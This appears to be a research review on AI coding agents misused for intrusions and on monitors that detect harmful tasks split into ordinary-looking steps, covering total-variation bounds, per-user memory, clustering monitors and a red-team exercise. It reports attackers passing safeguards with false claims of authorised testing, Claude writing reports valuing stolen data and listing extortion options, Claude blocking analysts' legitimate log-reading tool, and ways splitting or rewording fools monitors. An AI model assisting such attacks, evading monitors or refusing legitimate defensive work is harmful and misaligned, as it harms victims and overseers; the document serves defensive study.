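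Safeguards rarely interrupted this work. OALABS found nine recorded policy violations for Claude Opus 4.5 and one for GPT-5.2-Codex, fewer than one per hundred sessions. The attacker presented every request as part of an authorised test, and when one was blocked, he reworded it and stressed the authorisation again.

The attacker didn't divide the work carefully. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes vague requests that left the agent to find exposed services, write the attack code and collect the data. After each success, Claude wrote a report explaining how it had got in and estimating what the stolen data could earn, a task that put the result of the whole attack in front of it. Most of the policy violations came at this stage, often because the model identified selling the data as an unlikely end to a genuine test. The attacker still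 got a list of options, including extortion, but the logs don't show that he made any money.

These results may not generalise far, because the sessions come from one person, whom the investigators believe to be a young man with little experience, and he used models at least a generation behind the newest. The rate of violations is also approximate. He had taken the Claude installation from a software developer, and the session folders still contained some of the developer's work on websites. OALABS describes the 1,000 as attacker sessions, but if any were the developer's, the attacker's true rate of blocks was slightly higher.

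The stolen installation also creates a problem for defenders, because an honest developer had used the same instance of Claude before the attacker did. The attacker kept other stolen copies in his archives. In Sun and colleagues' terms, one linkable group contained the work of two unrelated parties. A monitor that judged the account by its long, harmless history would have classified the attacker as trustworthy.

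OALABS argues against responding with more refusals. Claude blocked its analysts several times while they were building a tool to read these logs, and they doubt that even people can reliably tell a real test from an attack. Talos found a similar but harmless case in its own material, in which an apparently legitimate bug hunter used an agent to produce more than 40 findings for a company that had invited such reports. The agent cooperated there too, as it should have. A later section discusses why models so readily accept false claims of permission, which is a question about authority.

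### Many agents and one cover story

An attack in July 2026 used the same simple pretext and divided the work among as many as eight agents, which ran in parallel over four days. Tom's Hardware reports the findings of Dream, an Israeli security company that recovered an archive of 1,395 files. The agents attacked a government that the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's, compromising at least 85 user accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records.

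SecurityBrief Asia reports that the system assigned separate agents to different targets and techniques. When one approach failed, another agent looked for an alternative. This division made the attack faster and more persistent, but Dream attributes the lack of resistance to the operators presenting the intrusion as an authorised penetration test. Dream couldn't determine which model the agents used, so its behaviour can't be compared with published refusal rates.

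The number of agents in an attack is poor evidence of how the attack got past safeguards. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator using 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries. An operator with that many targets has the same reasons to use many agents as Sumner, who used 64 to move Bun to Rust.

### Who ends up in the evidence

Because of how these cases became public, they probably overrepresent some kinds of attacker. Recovered logs come from people who made mistakes. The OALABS attacker ran his agents on a server that its owner could inspect, and once asked Claude to edit a résumé with his full name on it. The hackers in the Talos study had accidentally exposed their files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). In *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026) could watch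 an agent at work because somebody had left folders on its server open to anyone.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 attackers use agents, and half of them carefully split their tasks. Suppose also that 10% of the careless attackers expose their logs, but only 1% of the careful ones do. Investigators would recover, on average, 5 sets of logs without splitting and 0.5 with it. From those logs, they would estimate that about 9% of attacks used splitting, when the true figure was 50%.

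Reports from providers have a different bias, because they cover only attackers the provider caught. GTG-1002's sustained activity drew attention, and a slower group might still be operating undetected. Anthropic also notes that it can see only the use of Claude, so its reports miss any steps a group gives to another company's model. Providers also choose which cases to describe in detail. A misuse report that Anthropic issued in September 2026 covers dozens of groups, while GTG-1002 received its own full report.

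Both biases probably hide quiet, well-organised splitting, but that doesn't show it is common. Investigators would find few examples whether it was rare or was common but hard to detect. The cases do show that some attackers split their work, and that in early 2026 at least one unskilled attacker could break into many companies without splitting the work.

This may change as models improve. In DecompBench, the newer Claude Opus 5 refused nearly every harmful task given whole but few of those split into steps. The benchmark didn't test false claims of permission, so it's unclear how well they still work on such a model. If false claims work less well, attackers will have more reason to split tasks.

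A provider could get a better estimate by sampling accounts at random, flagged or not, and having reviewers read each account's sessions together. The sample would need to be very large. If one account in 10,000 were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain one harmful account on average. Reviewers could also miss a task spread over several accounts.

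## When a step cannot be told from ordinary work

Most of the attackers in those logs relied on a cover story because many of their steps looked suspicious without one. An attacker wouldn't need one if every step looked like work the company's agents already do. "Workflow indistinguishability" describes that situation, but it isn't an established term. The closest phrase in the research literature is "network-view indistinguishability", which *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) defines for agents that exchange encrypted messages while an attacker watches the traffic. The attacker sees only each message's identifier, time, length and direction. The defender in that setting wants different workflows to look alike, whereas a company monitoring its own agents wants harmful work to look different from ordinary work.

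The mathematics for the company's problem comes from *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026), which studies "distributed backdoors". In these attacks, an attacker splits a malicious program into fragments, several agents each pass one fragment along, and a final agent assembles and runs the program. Each fragment corresponds to a step, and the program corresponds to the assembled product.

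### Harmless steps and ordinary-looking steps

Hu and Wang distinguish two easily confused conditions. The first, local benignness, holds when every step is harmless in the monitor's view but the assembled product is harmful. Formally, an attack is locally benign if *h*(*v*(*x*ᵢ)) = 0 for every step *i* and *h*(*C*) = 1, where *v*(*x*ᵢ) is what the monitor sees of step *i*, *C* is the product assembled from all *K* steps, and *h* is a test that gives 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

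Local indistinguishability is about frequency. It compares how often the monitor would see each kind of observation in ordinary work and in an attack. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any set of observations:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = the maximum, over all sets *A*, of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

The distance is 0 if the two frequency patterns are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. An attack is locally indistinguishable to within ε if the distance is at most ε at every step.

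A step can be harmless and still stand out. Suppose a company's agents have never exported the staff list because nobody has needed it. The export would contain only what is already in the office phone book, so a ticket asking for it would pass any sensible test for harm. But if such tickets appear only in attacks, a monitor can catch every one, and the distance for that step is 1.

Ordinary steps can also be harmful. At a penetration testing company, agents might spend all day extracting scrambled passwords from clients' databases. Someone who misused those agents against a business that had never hired the company could file the same tickets in the same proportions. The distance between these tickets and the company's ordinary work would be 0, even though a cautious test would mark each step as harmful.

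Local indistinguishability is enough to make a local monitor fail. Hu and Wang write that local benignness is also required, but their proof doesn't use it, and the monitor at the penetration-testing company would fail without it. Local benignness makes the attack a genuine split task, in which the harm arises from combining the steps. DecompBench's guard models labelled about 97% of the steps harmless, which is good evidence of local benignness but not of local indistinguishability, because the benchmark contains no ordinary steps for comparison.

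### The limit on a per-step monitor

If the distance is at most ε, the true positive rate of any detector that sees one step at a time can exceed its false positive rate by at most ε. To prove this, let φ(*o*) be the probability that the detector flags observation *o*. For a deterministic detector, φ(*o*) is always 0 or 1, while for a randomized one it can also be in between.

1. The true positive rate is the sum of φ(*o*) × *P*attack(*o*) over all observations. The false positive rate is the sum of φ(*o*) × *P*ordinary(*o*).
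2. Subtracting one from the other gives the sum of φ(*o*) × [*P*attack(*o*) − *P*ordinary(*o*)].
3. Remove every observation that is more common in ordinary work than in attacks. Those terms are zero or negative, so removing them cannot make the sum smaller.
4. Replace φ(*o*) with 1 in the remaining terms. Since φ is never more than 1, this cannot make the sum smaller either.
5. The result is the total amount by which attacks exceed ordinary work on the observations that attacks favour. No other set of observations shows a larger difference, so this total is the total variation distance, which is at most ε.

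The argument holds however the detector reaches its decision. Replacing a small classifier with the best available model changes φ but not the limit.

Suppose that a company has three types of ticket, and that a monitor sees only the type.

| Ticket type | Ordinary work | Attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 50% | 45% | −5 points |
| Documentation | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Data export | 20% | 25% | +5 points |

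The distance is 0.05. A monitor that flags every data export flags 25% of the attack's tickets and 20% of ordinary ones, a difference of five points, which is the limit. Flagging documentation as well raises both rates by 30 points and leaves the difference at five. If the monitor flags only half of the exports, chosen at random, the rates fall to 12.5% and 10%, and the difference falls to 2.5 points.

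In the earlier example of a company with 10,010 tickets a month, ten of them harmful, the export rule would flag about 2,000 innocent tickets and two or three harmful ones. The security team would need more than 330 hours to review them at ten minutes each. About one flagged ticket in 800 would be harmful, compared with one in 1,001 if the team picked tickets at random.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) had already used total variation distance to set a similar limit on detectors of machine-written text. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, states the bound in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of innocent cases the monitor lets through. The best possible balanced accuracy is ½ + ½TV, or 52.5% in the ticket example. Xu also shows that a detector that fully knows both sets of frequencies can always reach this figure by flagging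 whatever is more common in attacks.

The bound limits the difference between the two rates, but equal differences can have very different practical value. Suppose the attack's tickets are 45% bug fixes, 30% documentation, 20% exports and 5% a fourth type that never occurs in ordinary work. The distance is still 0.05, but flagging the fourth type catches 5% of the attack's tickets with no false alarms.

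A company could also check every step and raise an alarm for the whole project if any step is flagged. Hu and Wang show that, with *K* steps and a false positive rate of α per step, this catches at most *K*(α + ε) of attacks. For three steps, a 1% false positive rate and an ε of 0.05, the limit is 18%. Increasing α raises this limit but causes many more false alarms. If α is 1/*K* and the errors are independent, about 63% of innocent projects with many steps will set off the alarm.

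This ceiling is uninformative for long attacks, since with 50 steps and the same rates it comes to 300%. The company's chance of catching such an attack depends on what kind of difference the 0.05 represents. If it comes from the fourth ticket type, and each step is an independent draw, the chance that at least one of the 50 steps reveals the attack is about 92%. If it comes from slightly more frequent exports, an alarm on exports would go off for practically every innocent project of that length.

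### Two steps seen together

The bound depends on what the monitor can see, so a monitor that sees more may have a much higher limit. Suppose one agent exports survey answers for either London or Leeds, and another exports the staff list for one of the same two offices. In ordinary work, the two choices are independent and each office is equally likely. In an attack, the offices always match, because the attacker needs to join the two tables.

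| Answers, staff list | Ordinary work | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| London, London | 25% | 50% |
| London, Leeds | 25% | 0% |
| Leeds, London | 25% | 0% |
| Leeds, Leeds | 25% | 50% |

A monitor that sees one ticket finds London half the time and Leeds half the time, whether or not there is an attack. The distance for each step is 0, so no detector that sees only one step can do better than guessing. The distance for the pair is 0.5. A rule that flags matching offices catches every attack but also flags half of the innocent pairs.

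More pairs from the same source would help. If someone orders three independent pairs of exports, ordinary work produces three matches only one time in eight, so the distance rises to 0.875. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) makes this point in reply to the claim that machine-written text cannot be detected. Even if the distance for one sentence is small, it approaches 1 as a detector judges more sentences from the same account together.

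The monitor needs to know which tickets form a pair. If the company handles 100 exports of each kind in a month, there are 10,000 possible pairs, and about 5,000 of them match by chance.

A monitor may be able to detect an attack even when each step looks like ordinary work, because the sequence as a whole can differ. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety Does Not Compose* that a monitor's true and false positive rates must be equal if the full sequence of observations, including anything the agent recalls from memory, has the same joint distribution in attacks and in matched innocent work. Many monitors clear their record of risk when a session ends, but Wu and colleagues point out that this doesn't by itself make the sequences match. A monitor with no memory of earlier sessions could still detect, for example, that an agent has opened a file left by one of them.

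Some violations can't be detected even from the complete record of a run. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that may share when its user is free but must not let its offers depend on why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when the busy period is an ordinary meeting and Thursday when it is a confidential interview. Either offer would be proper on its own, and the breach appears only when someone compares the two runs. Since each run is compliant by itself, a monitor that never flags compliant runs can't flag either one.

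Pandey and colleagues showed an example of this kind to nine language models acting as judges. The judges almost always approved its actions when they saw them one at a time, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. This result is separate from Hu and Wang's bound because it concerns what can be proved from a single run and doesn't involve frequencies. The staff survey is an easier case because one run, read alongside the promise of anonymity, is enough to reveal the harm.

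### How detectors did in tests

Hu and Wang report most of their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate as its alarm threshold changes. The area is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means the detector ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round, so reversing its scores would make it very good.

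The bound also limits AUROC to ½ + TV − ½TV². For the three ticket types, where TV is 0.05, the limit is about 0.55. A high AUROC therefore proves that the steps are distinguishable, but a low one may only mean that the detector is poor.

High benchmark scores can also mislead because a monitor may be measuring an accident of how the researchers collected the data. R-Judge is a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent records. Hu and Wang built a detector that used only the length of each record, and it scored 0.940, nearly as high as a detector that read everything. When they made the unsafe records match the safe ones in length, the length detector's score fell to 0.500.

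They therefore built a test that kept the malicious program the same and varied only how much of it was visible in each fragment. One monitor looked for a visible path from an untrusted source to a sensitive destination. Another scored each fragment on statistical features such as its length and vocabulary.

| What one fragment showed | Path monitor, AUROC | Statistical monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
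| A visible path | 1.000 | 0.86–0.87 |
| Odd-looking text, no visible path | 0.500 | 0.92–1.00 |
| Partly ordinary words | 0.500 | 0.63–0.71 |
| Ordinary-looking sentences | 0.500 | 0.60 |

Each monitor worked only when the fragments contained the kind of evidence it checked for. The statistical monitor did very well on fragments that looked strange, so splitting alone didn't defeat it.

AgentDojo, a benchmark built by other researchers, was a harder test because it includes a trained detector for prompt injections. The detector scored between 0.82 and 0.84 when Hu and Wang only split the attack, but about 0.50 when each fragment was also benign on its own. It gave those fragments an average score of 0.046, compared with 0.049 for real, innocent tool outputs. The attack became detectable again when a monitor examined how the fragments fitted together.

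Hu and Wang ran the locally benign attack from start to finish 50 times on each of four open models, with the monitors set to a 5% false positive rate. Without a monitor, the attack succeeded in 58% of runs on the weakest model and 100% on the two largest. Adding either of the monitors that looked for local evidence did not change these success rates.

### Do attacks come that close to ordinary work?

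Hu and Wang don't show that the bound caused these failures. They never estimate the total variation distance, and some of their own results suggest that it was large. In one set of tests, the statistical monitor scored around 0.5, while a simple check for computer code scored 1.000 on the same fragments, each of which contained a piece of the program. Hu and Wang acknowledge this and treat the AgentDojo result as their evidence against stronger detectors.

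In another test, the per-step monitor scored 0.000 whether the task was split into two, three or five fragments, because it ranked every attack as less suspicious than every innocent case. It caught no attacks, but reversing its scores would have produced a perfect detector. The steps were therefore easy to distinguish, and the monitor failed because it relied on the wrong difference.

Xu measured how much available evidence language models overlook, with a test in which the distance was known. In the test, an assistant answered a request for a personal detail with either the user's own information or another customer's. When both values came from the same pool, the distance was 0, and the nine models did no better than guessing, as the bound requires. When the wrong value was of a different kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, the distance was 1. On these cases, a 20-line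 program scored 100%, but the models averaged 60.9%.

Asking the models to check whether the value suited the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may need less help. Even so, a company can learn very little about ε from a monitor that scores near chance.

Xu also found that model judges are unreliable at judging whether cases look alike. Two judges approved all 40 scenarios in an earlier version of the test. A simple count then showed that the other customer's value was larger or later in 25 of the 28 pairs where the comparison made sense, so a monitor could have scored well just by comparing the values. Fixing this bias overturned three of the study's findings.

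Tests with simulated attackers suggest that the difference between harmful steps and ordinary work is often small but not zero. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) split cybersecurity tasks across separate accounts. At modest false positive rates, a monitor that read one account at a time caught about 20% of these attacks, but it caught nearly all attacks split within a single conversation. In a later test with simulated traffic, where innocent conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to one, the best single-account monitor caught 55% of campaigns while flagging 1.47% of innocent conversations.

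The 55% can't be compared directly with ε, because Brown and colleagues counted a campaign as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its requests. Suppose a campaign had ten conversations and the monitor flagged each independently. The monitor could then catch 55% of such campaigns by flagging only 7.7% of their conversations, about six points more than its rate for innocent ones. So a monitor can catch many attacks even when the distance per conversation is small, at least if the attacks are long.

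Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, found a larger difference. Their detector judged each session separately and caught 44.6% of split attacks, and 96.2% of its alarms were correct. They describe their 336 cases as balanced. If half were attacks, the detector caught 75 of 168 attacks and raised three false alarms on the other 168 cases, a difference of about 43 points. But the innocent cases were a mix of failed attacks and ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Many of the ordinary conversations probably look quite unlike the steps of an attack, which would make attacks easier to detect than on a company's ticket board.

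The choice of innocent cases matters just as much in the staff survey. The distance is 0 if the harmful project is compared with its harmless twin, because their tickets match word for word. But the distance for the third step is close to 1 if the comparison is with all the company's tickets, since hardly any ordinary ticket attaches names to survey answers. A rule that flagged every such ticket would catch the harmful project with few false alarms, though it would also flag the harmless twin.

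This gives some reason to doubt that many real attacks reach a very small ε against a company's whole workload. A harmful task needs particular steps, and their mix is unlikely to match the company's usual work. The distance is probably much smaller between an attack and innocent projects that need the same steps. Those projects also produce the false alarms that are hardest for a security team to dismiss.

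### What the bound leaves open

The bound applies to whatever the monitor observes, whether that is prompts, tool calls, file sizes or times of day. If an attacker rewords requests until they resemble ordinary ones, ε falls for a monitor that reads only requests, but the tool calls may still differ. With the right rule, a monitor that reads both can always do at least as well as one that reads only requests, because it can ignore the tool calls.

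Isak and Dressman also argue that defenders should track what a user has obtained, because outputs are harder to fake than stated intentions. That may well be true of many attackers, but it doesn't follow from the bound. In the staff survey, the harmful and harmless projects involve the same requests and produce the same outputs.

The proof holds for any number of steps and any kind of harm, but the experiments are much narrower. Hu and Wang mainly split a data-stealing program into three fragments within one episode. Their per-step monitor did far better when they split the attack into ten fragments, with an AUROC of 0.972 and a detection rate of 90%. They didn't test steps spread over separate sessions or attackers who adapt fully to the monitor, and they tried only one harmful instruction written in ordinary language. The staff survey also has three steps, but they run in separate sessions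 and produce a web page with no malicious code.

Estimating ε for that kind of work would require a large sample of harmless projects that need the same steps. Sun and colleagues collected innocent requests for the pieces of their harmful tasks, and these are closer to such a sample than ordinary chat is. A company would also need to run the comparison on its own tickets, because exporting a staff list might be routine in one office and very rare in another.

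## Deciding which steps belong together

The three survey tickets are on one board, so a person who already suspected something could read them together, but a monitor has to pick them out from everything else the company's agents did that month. How the monitor groups activity before judging it determines which split tasks it could detect.

### The unit a monitor judges

A monitor's unit is the activity it judges together. The smallest unit is a single request. A monitor that judges each request separately can catch an openly harmful step but cannot see that a task has been split, and Hu and Wang's bound limits what it can do when the steps look ordinary. A monitor that judges whole sessions can find a task split across the turns of one conversation, and one that judges all of a user's activity can also find a task that one account spreads over several sessions. A monitor that judges groups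 of accounts can expose one person behind many accounts, provided the right accounts are grouped together. A monitor that covers a whole organisation can find a task split among several employees' agents.

In the staff survey case, how much activity has to be reviewed together depends on who filed the tickets. If one employee filed all three from one account, a per-user monitor would cover every step. If three employees filed one each, the company would have to compare their work.

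Larger units also include more innocent work. Suppose 50 employees each file ten tickets a week. A monitor that checks every set of three tickets from the same employee has 120 sets to consider per person, or 6,000 in all. If the three tickets can come from anyone in the company, there are about 20.7 million sets, and many will look suspicious by coincidence.

The unit also changes what a published rate means, so a reader can't rank monitors that use different units by comparing their percentages. Pramod and colleagues report the share of transcripts that a monitor flags, while Isak and Dressman combine evidence from all of a user's sessions. Brown and colleagues count whole attack campaigns as the harmful cases and single conversations as the innocent ones.

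### Who can see what

A monitor can use only the records its operator controls. Pramod and colleagues explain that someone who runs every agent in a system can put all the agents' records in time order and read them as one, while someone who runs only a few agents has to treat the others as black boxes. They suggest watching the orchestrator's record, because it contains every step the orchestrator sent out. That works for a company checking its own system, but an attacker may run the orchestrator elsewhere, as in Brown and colleagues' tests, where the monitor saw only the subagents' conversations.

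Four kinds of organisation usually hold part of the record. The table gives a typical division, though contracts and settings can change it.

| | Usually sees | Usually doesn't see | In the staff survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, replies and tool calls that pass through its models, with account and payment details | Work done with other models, or what people do with the results | All three sessions, if the agents use its models |
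| Employer | Tickets, staff accounts, internal documents, and agent logs if it collects them | Employees' personal accounts, and other companies' work | The tickets and the survey invitation |
| Code host | Repositories, proposed changes, automated pipelines and the accounts behind them | The prompts behind a change, or work that never enters a repository | The program that joins the tables, if an agent saved it there |
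| Cloud host | Which accounts used which machines and storage, when, and how much data moved | The purpose of the work, and often the contents of the data | Two exports and a new web page |

None of the four sees everything. In the survey case, the employer is best placed to connect the steps because only it has a record that anonymity was promised. In an attack on outsiders, such as GTG-1002, the attackers' own organisation won't be looking for misuse, so the model provider may have the best view of the planning and the target's cloud host the best view of the damage. Even if one company fills two of these roles, someone still has to compare the two sets of records.

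### Reading the conversation as it grows

The narrowest defence covers a single session. In June 2025 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor, which rereads the conversation as each new request arrives and judges whether the requests add up to something harmful. They also built a test set, DecomposedHarm. Its agent portion has 582 harmful and 583 benign tasks, all divided into smaller requests. Pramod and colleagues turned these tasks into full agent transcripts for their October 2026 benchmark and tested 17 monitor configurations on the whole benchmark.

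The results below are for monitors that used Google's Gemma 4 model and flagged at most 10% of benign transcripts. The last column counts only flags that came at a useful moment, and the next part explains what counts as useful.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Flagged at any point | Flagged at a useful moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, judging what the requests add up to | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
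| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Passages that one model picks out and another judges | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

A monitor that read the whole conversation flagged about 95% of harmful transcripts, up from 78% for one that read a single message at a time. The single-message monitor still did fairly well, so many of these transcripts must contain a message that looks suspicious on its own. They are easier to catch than DecompBench's steps, which guard models nearly always allowed.

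The monitor's performance also depended on what it was prompted to judge. On prompt injections, its AUROC was 0.521, little better than guessing, when it was prompted to judge the requests as a whole. When it was prompted to judge the agent's latest action in the same conversation, its AUROC was 0.985. A company that faces both threats can use the second prompt with very little loss in performance on split tasks.

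A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each message costs more to run than one that reads each message once. In a 30-message conversation, the first processes 465 messages and the second processes 30. Cheaper models can offset some of that cost. The sequential monitors still scored at least 0.90 on split tasks using a model with only two billion parameters, which supports Chen and colleagues' claim that small models do this job well.

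Giving a monitor more history isn't always enough. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task over several pull requests. Monitors that only received more history missed the task. The one that caught it kept a running record of suspicion.

### What counts as early

A flag that arrives after an agent has sent stolen data to an attacker is useful to investigators but can't bring the data back. Most tests of monitors ignore this and credit a flag anywhere in the transcript. Pramod and colleagues credit only the flags that fall inside their harm window. If *E* is the agent's first commitment to a concretely harmful action, *O*exec the tool call that carries out the final goal and *t*\* the message that draws the monitor's first flag, the flag is well timed when

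*E* ≤ *t*\* ≤ *O*exec

In one transcript, the agent drafts a deceptive email to a company's staff at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and finishes stealing financial data at message 68. A flag at message 14 is too early by this definition, because an unsent draft has hurt nobody. Any first flag from message 25 to message 68 counts, so a monitor that misses the first harmful email still has until message 68 to prevent the theft.

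Attacks like this one, with smaller harms on the way to the main one, were common in the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 labelled the first harmful commitment in 1,059 transcripts. In 636 of them (about 60%), that commitment came before the agent committed to the final goal. The median gap between the two across all 1,059 was eight messages. So a defender may not need to work out the whole plan, since an unauthorised login is reason enough to stop an agent, whatever its final goal.

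The 60% figure may be too high for real attacks. The model that wrote the agent's side of the transcripts could see the attacker's goal, and it sometimes acted on that goal before the user's requests called for it. The labels are also uncertain. When a model from another company labelled 40 of the transcripts independently, it chose exactly the same message in 27.

Most badly timed flags came too early. Some of these flags are hard to fault, because the monitor flagged the user's request one message before the agent agreed to act on it. Allowing a grace period of four messages raised the well-timed share by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors compared. Other early flags came on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one of 21 early flags the researchers read, nothing harmful had appeared. A monitor that stops work at that stage would also stop many innocent projects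 that begin the same way. The timing scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each monitor's threshold on the same transcripts they used to score it. Setting the threshold on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's well-timed share on split tasks by about 12 points on average.

The staff survey has almost no window of this kind. The exports harm nobody, and the same ticket covers both joining the tables and putting the page online, so a monitor would have to stop the third agent between those two steps.

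### Remembering what a user has asked for

A sequential monitor loses its record when the session ends. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested monitors that instead keep a record for each user. The simplest one read up to about 100 of a user's most recent requests. It worked well when half of the requests were harmful but failed when innocent requests pushed the harmful ones out of the record.

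Their improved version gives every request a suspicion score and keeps the 30 highest-scoring ones, however old they are. When the user sends a new request, a language model reads the saved requests and decides whether the user is misusing the service.

Suppose a user sends 400 requests, and eight of them, spread evenly, are steps in a harmful task. The latest 100 requests contain about two of the steps. The 30 saved requests can contain all eight, but only if each step scores higher than most of the user's innocent requests. If the scores carried no information, the saved requests would be a random sample and would contain 0.6 harmful steps on average. Memory can therefore collect weak signals, but each step must produce some signal for the monitor to save it.

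Llama 3 70B's AUROC rose from 0.71 when scored on single requests to 0.86 when scored on users. A version of Llama Guard trained on examples of the attack improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Large numbers of innocent requests still raised the false positive rate significantly for every model tested. The models are old now, but the innocent cases were well chosen, because they were pieces of technical questions on related subjects that leading models answer freely. These are much closer to the harmful requests than ordinary chat would be.

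Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, tracks what a user has obtained across sessions. Experts first list the components each harm requires. After each session, a language model marks each component as present or absent in the assistant's output. Magnet counts a component as obtained once it appears in any session, and flags a user who has obtained a set share of the components for any one harm.

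With a list for the staff survey, the record would look like this:

| | Anonymous answers | Staff list | Joined table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Combined | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The design's main advantage is that a hundred more sessions about something else would not change the bottom row. But the harmless survey, in which respondents agreed to be named, produces the same row. Magnet can show that the three steps belong together, but not whether anyone objects to the result.

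In tests, Magnet caught 75.0% of split attacks, compared with 44.6% for the same model judging sessions separately. A simpler detector that kept each user's 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions. If half of the 336 test cases were attacks, the two detectors differ by about five cases. Magnet held up better when the researchers filled the record with copies of one harmful session. With 25 copies, its catch rate fell from 73% to 66%, while the simpler detector's fell from 59% to 43%.

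Magnet can detect only harms for which someone has written a list of components. It also assumes that an attacker keeps one user ID. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through things that are harder to multiply, such as payment cards, devices or internet addresses. Brown and colleagues point out in the 2025 study that opening many accounts takes effort, especially if the provider checks identities, and that the pattern of new accounts may attract attention. An attacker with enough money or stolen accounts can still use many accounts.

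### Clustering requests from different accounts

The monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 doesn't need to know who owns an account. It groups requests by how similar they are, on the theory that the steps of one attack share traces of its objective even when their wording hides it. For each new request, it works as follows:

1. **Score.** A standard per-step monitor reads the request and the conversation around it, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
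2. **Embed.** Another model converts the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. **Assign to a cluster.** The system compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster. The request joins the closest one and shifts its centre slightly, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
4. **Add up weak evidence.** Each cluster keeps its suspicious requests, without duplicates. The system adds the *k* highest scores and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. It also requires *k* earlier requests above a minimum score, so that one alarming request can't trigger a review of the cluster by itself.
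5. **Escalate.** If the cluster passes both tests, or if the new request is suspicious enough alone, a second language model reads it beside the most suspicious entries in the cluster. That model then allows or refuses the new request.

As an invented example of the fourth stage, suppose *k* is 4, the total must exceed 1.5, the minimum score is 0.25, and a single request needs a score of 0.7 to go to the second model alone. Five accounts send similar requests that score 0.35, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.40. All are well below 0.7, so none is sent alone. The first four total exactly 1.50, which doesn't exceed the threshold. The fifth raises the sum of the four highest scores to 1.60, and the second model then reads the requests together.

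Comparing requests with cluster centres keeps the system fast. If the system stored a million earlier conversations in 2,000 clusters, it would compare each new request with 2,000 centres instead of a million conversations. The second model is slow and expensive, but few requests reach it. For about 99% of traffic, the delay was close to that of the standard monitor alone.

The second model's instructions give more weight to evidence repeated across sessions than within one, and tell it not to refuse a request just because someone mentions a software vulnerability. Both rules make sense for catching campaigns, but the first creates a problem for groups of honest people who do similar work.

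### How much clustering helped

Brown and colleagues tested the system on cybersecurity exercises that an orchestrator had divided among subagents. They hid each attack in real records of coding agents and web assistants, first with ten harmless conversations for every harmful one and then with a hundred. The standard monitor used the same language model but judged each conversation separately.

| Innocent conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations refused |
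|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The fairest comparison is at a hundred to one, where both monitors refused 1.47% of innocent conversations. Clustering caught 65.8% of campaigns there, and the standard monitor caught 55%. At the more sensitive setting, clustering caught 85.0%. To match that, the standard monitor would have had to refuse 9.01% of innocent conversations, about twice as many as clustering did.

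Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows. The table doesn't show this directly, because the false positive rates differ between the two levels of traffic. The advantage is between 6 and 12 points with ten innocent conversations for every harmful one, and about 11 points with a hundred. The table does show that campaigns are harder to detect when there is more innocent traffic. Catching about 85% of them meant refusing roughly 3% of innocent conversations at ten to one and 4.30% at a hundred to one. Real services probably have far more than a hundred innocent conversations for every harmful one, so these results may be optimistic.

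The more sensitive setting also stopped attacks sooner. Near the slow end of the distribution, the number of harmful steps before detection fell by nearly a third, from 37.2 to 25.4. This measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns.

These were attacks on computer systems, and both monitors had instructions about that kind of misuse. The staff survey would probably go undetected. Its three tickets might well land in the same cluster, along with other requests about personnel data, but each would have such a low suspicion score that adding the scores together would not help.

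### The red-team exercise

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with access to its scores and cluster assignments. They made more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs.

Brown and colleagues found two weaknesses in the system. Superficial differences between related requests could scatter an attack over neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause innocent people's requests to fail. They then changed the system to draw evidence from several related clusters and tightened the rules on which requests it keeps.

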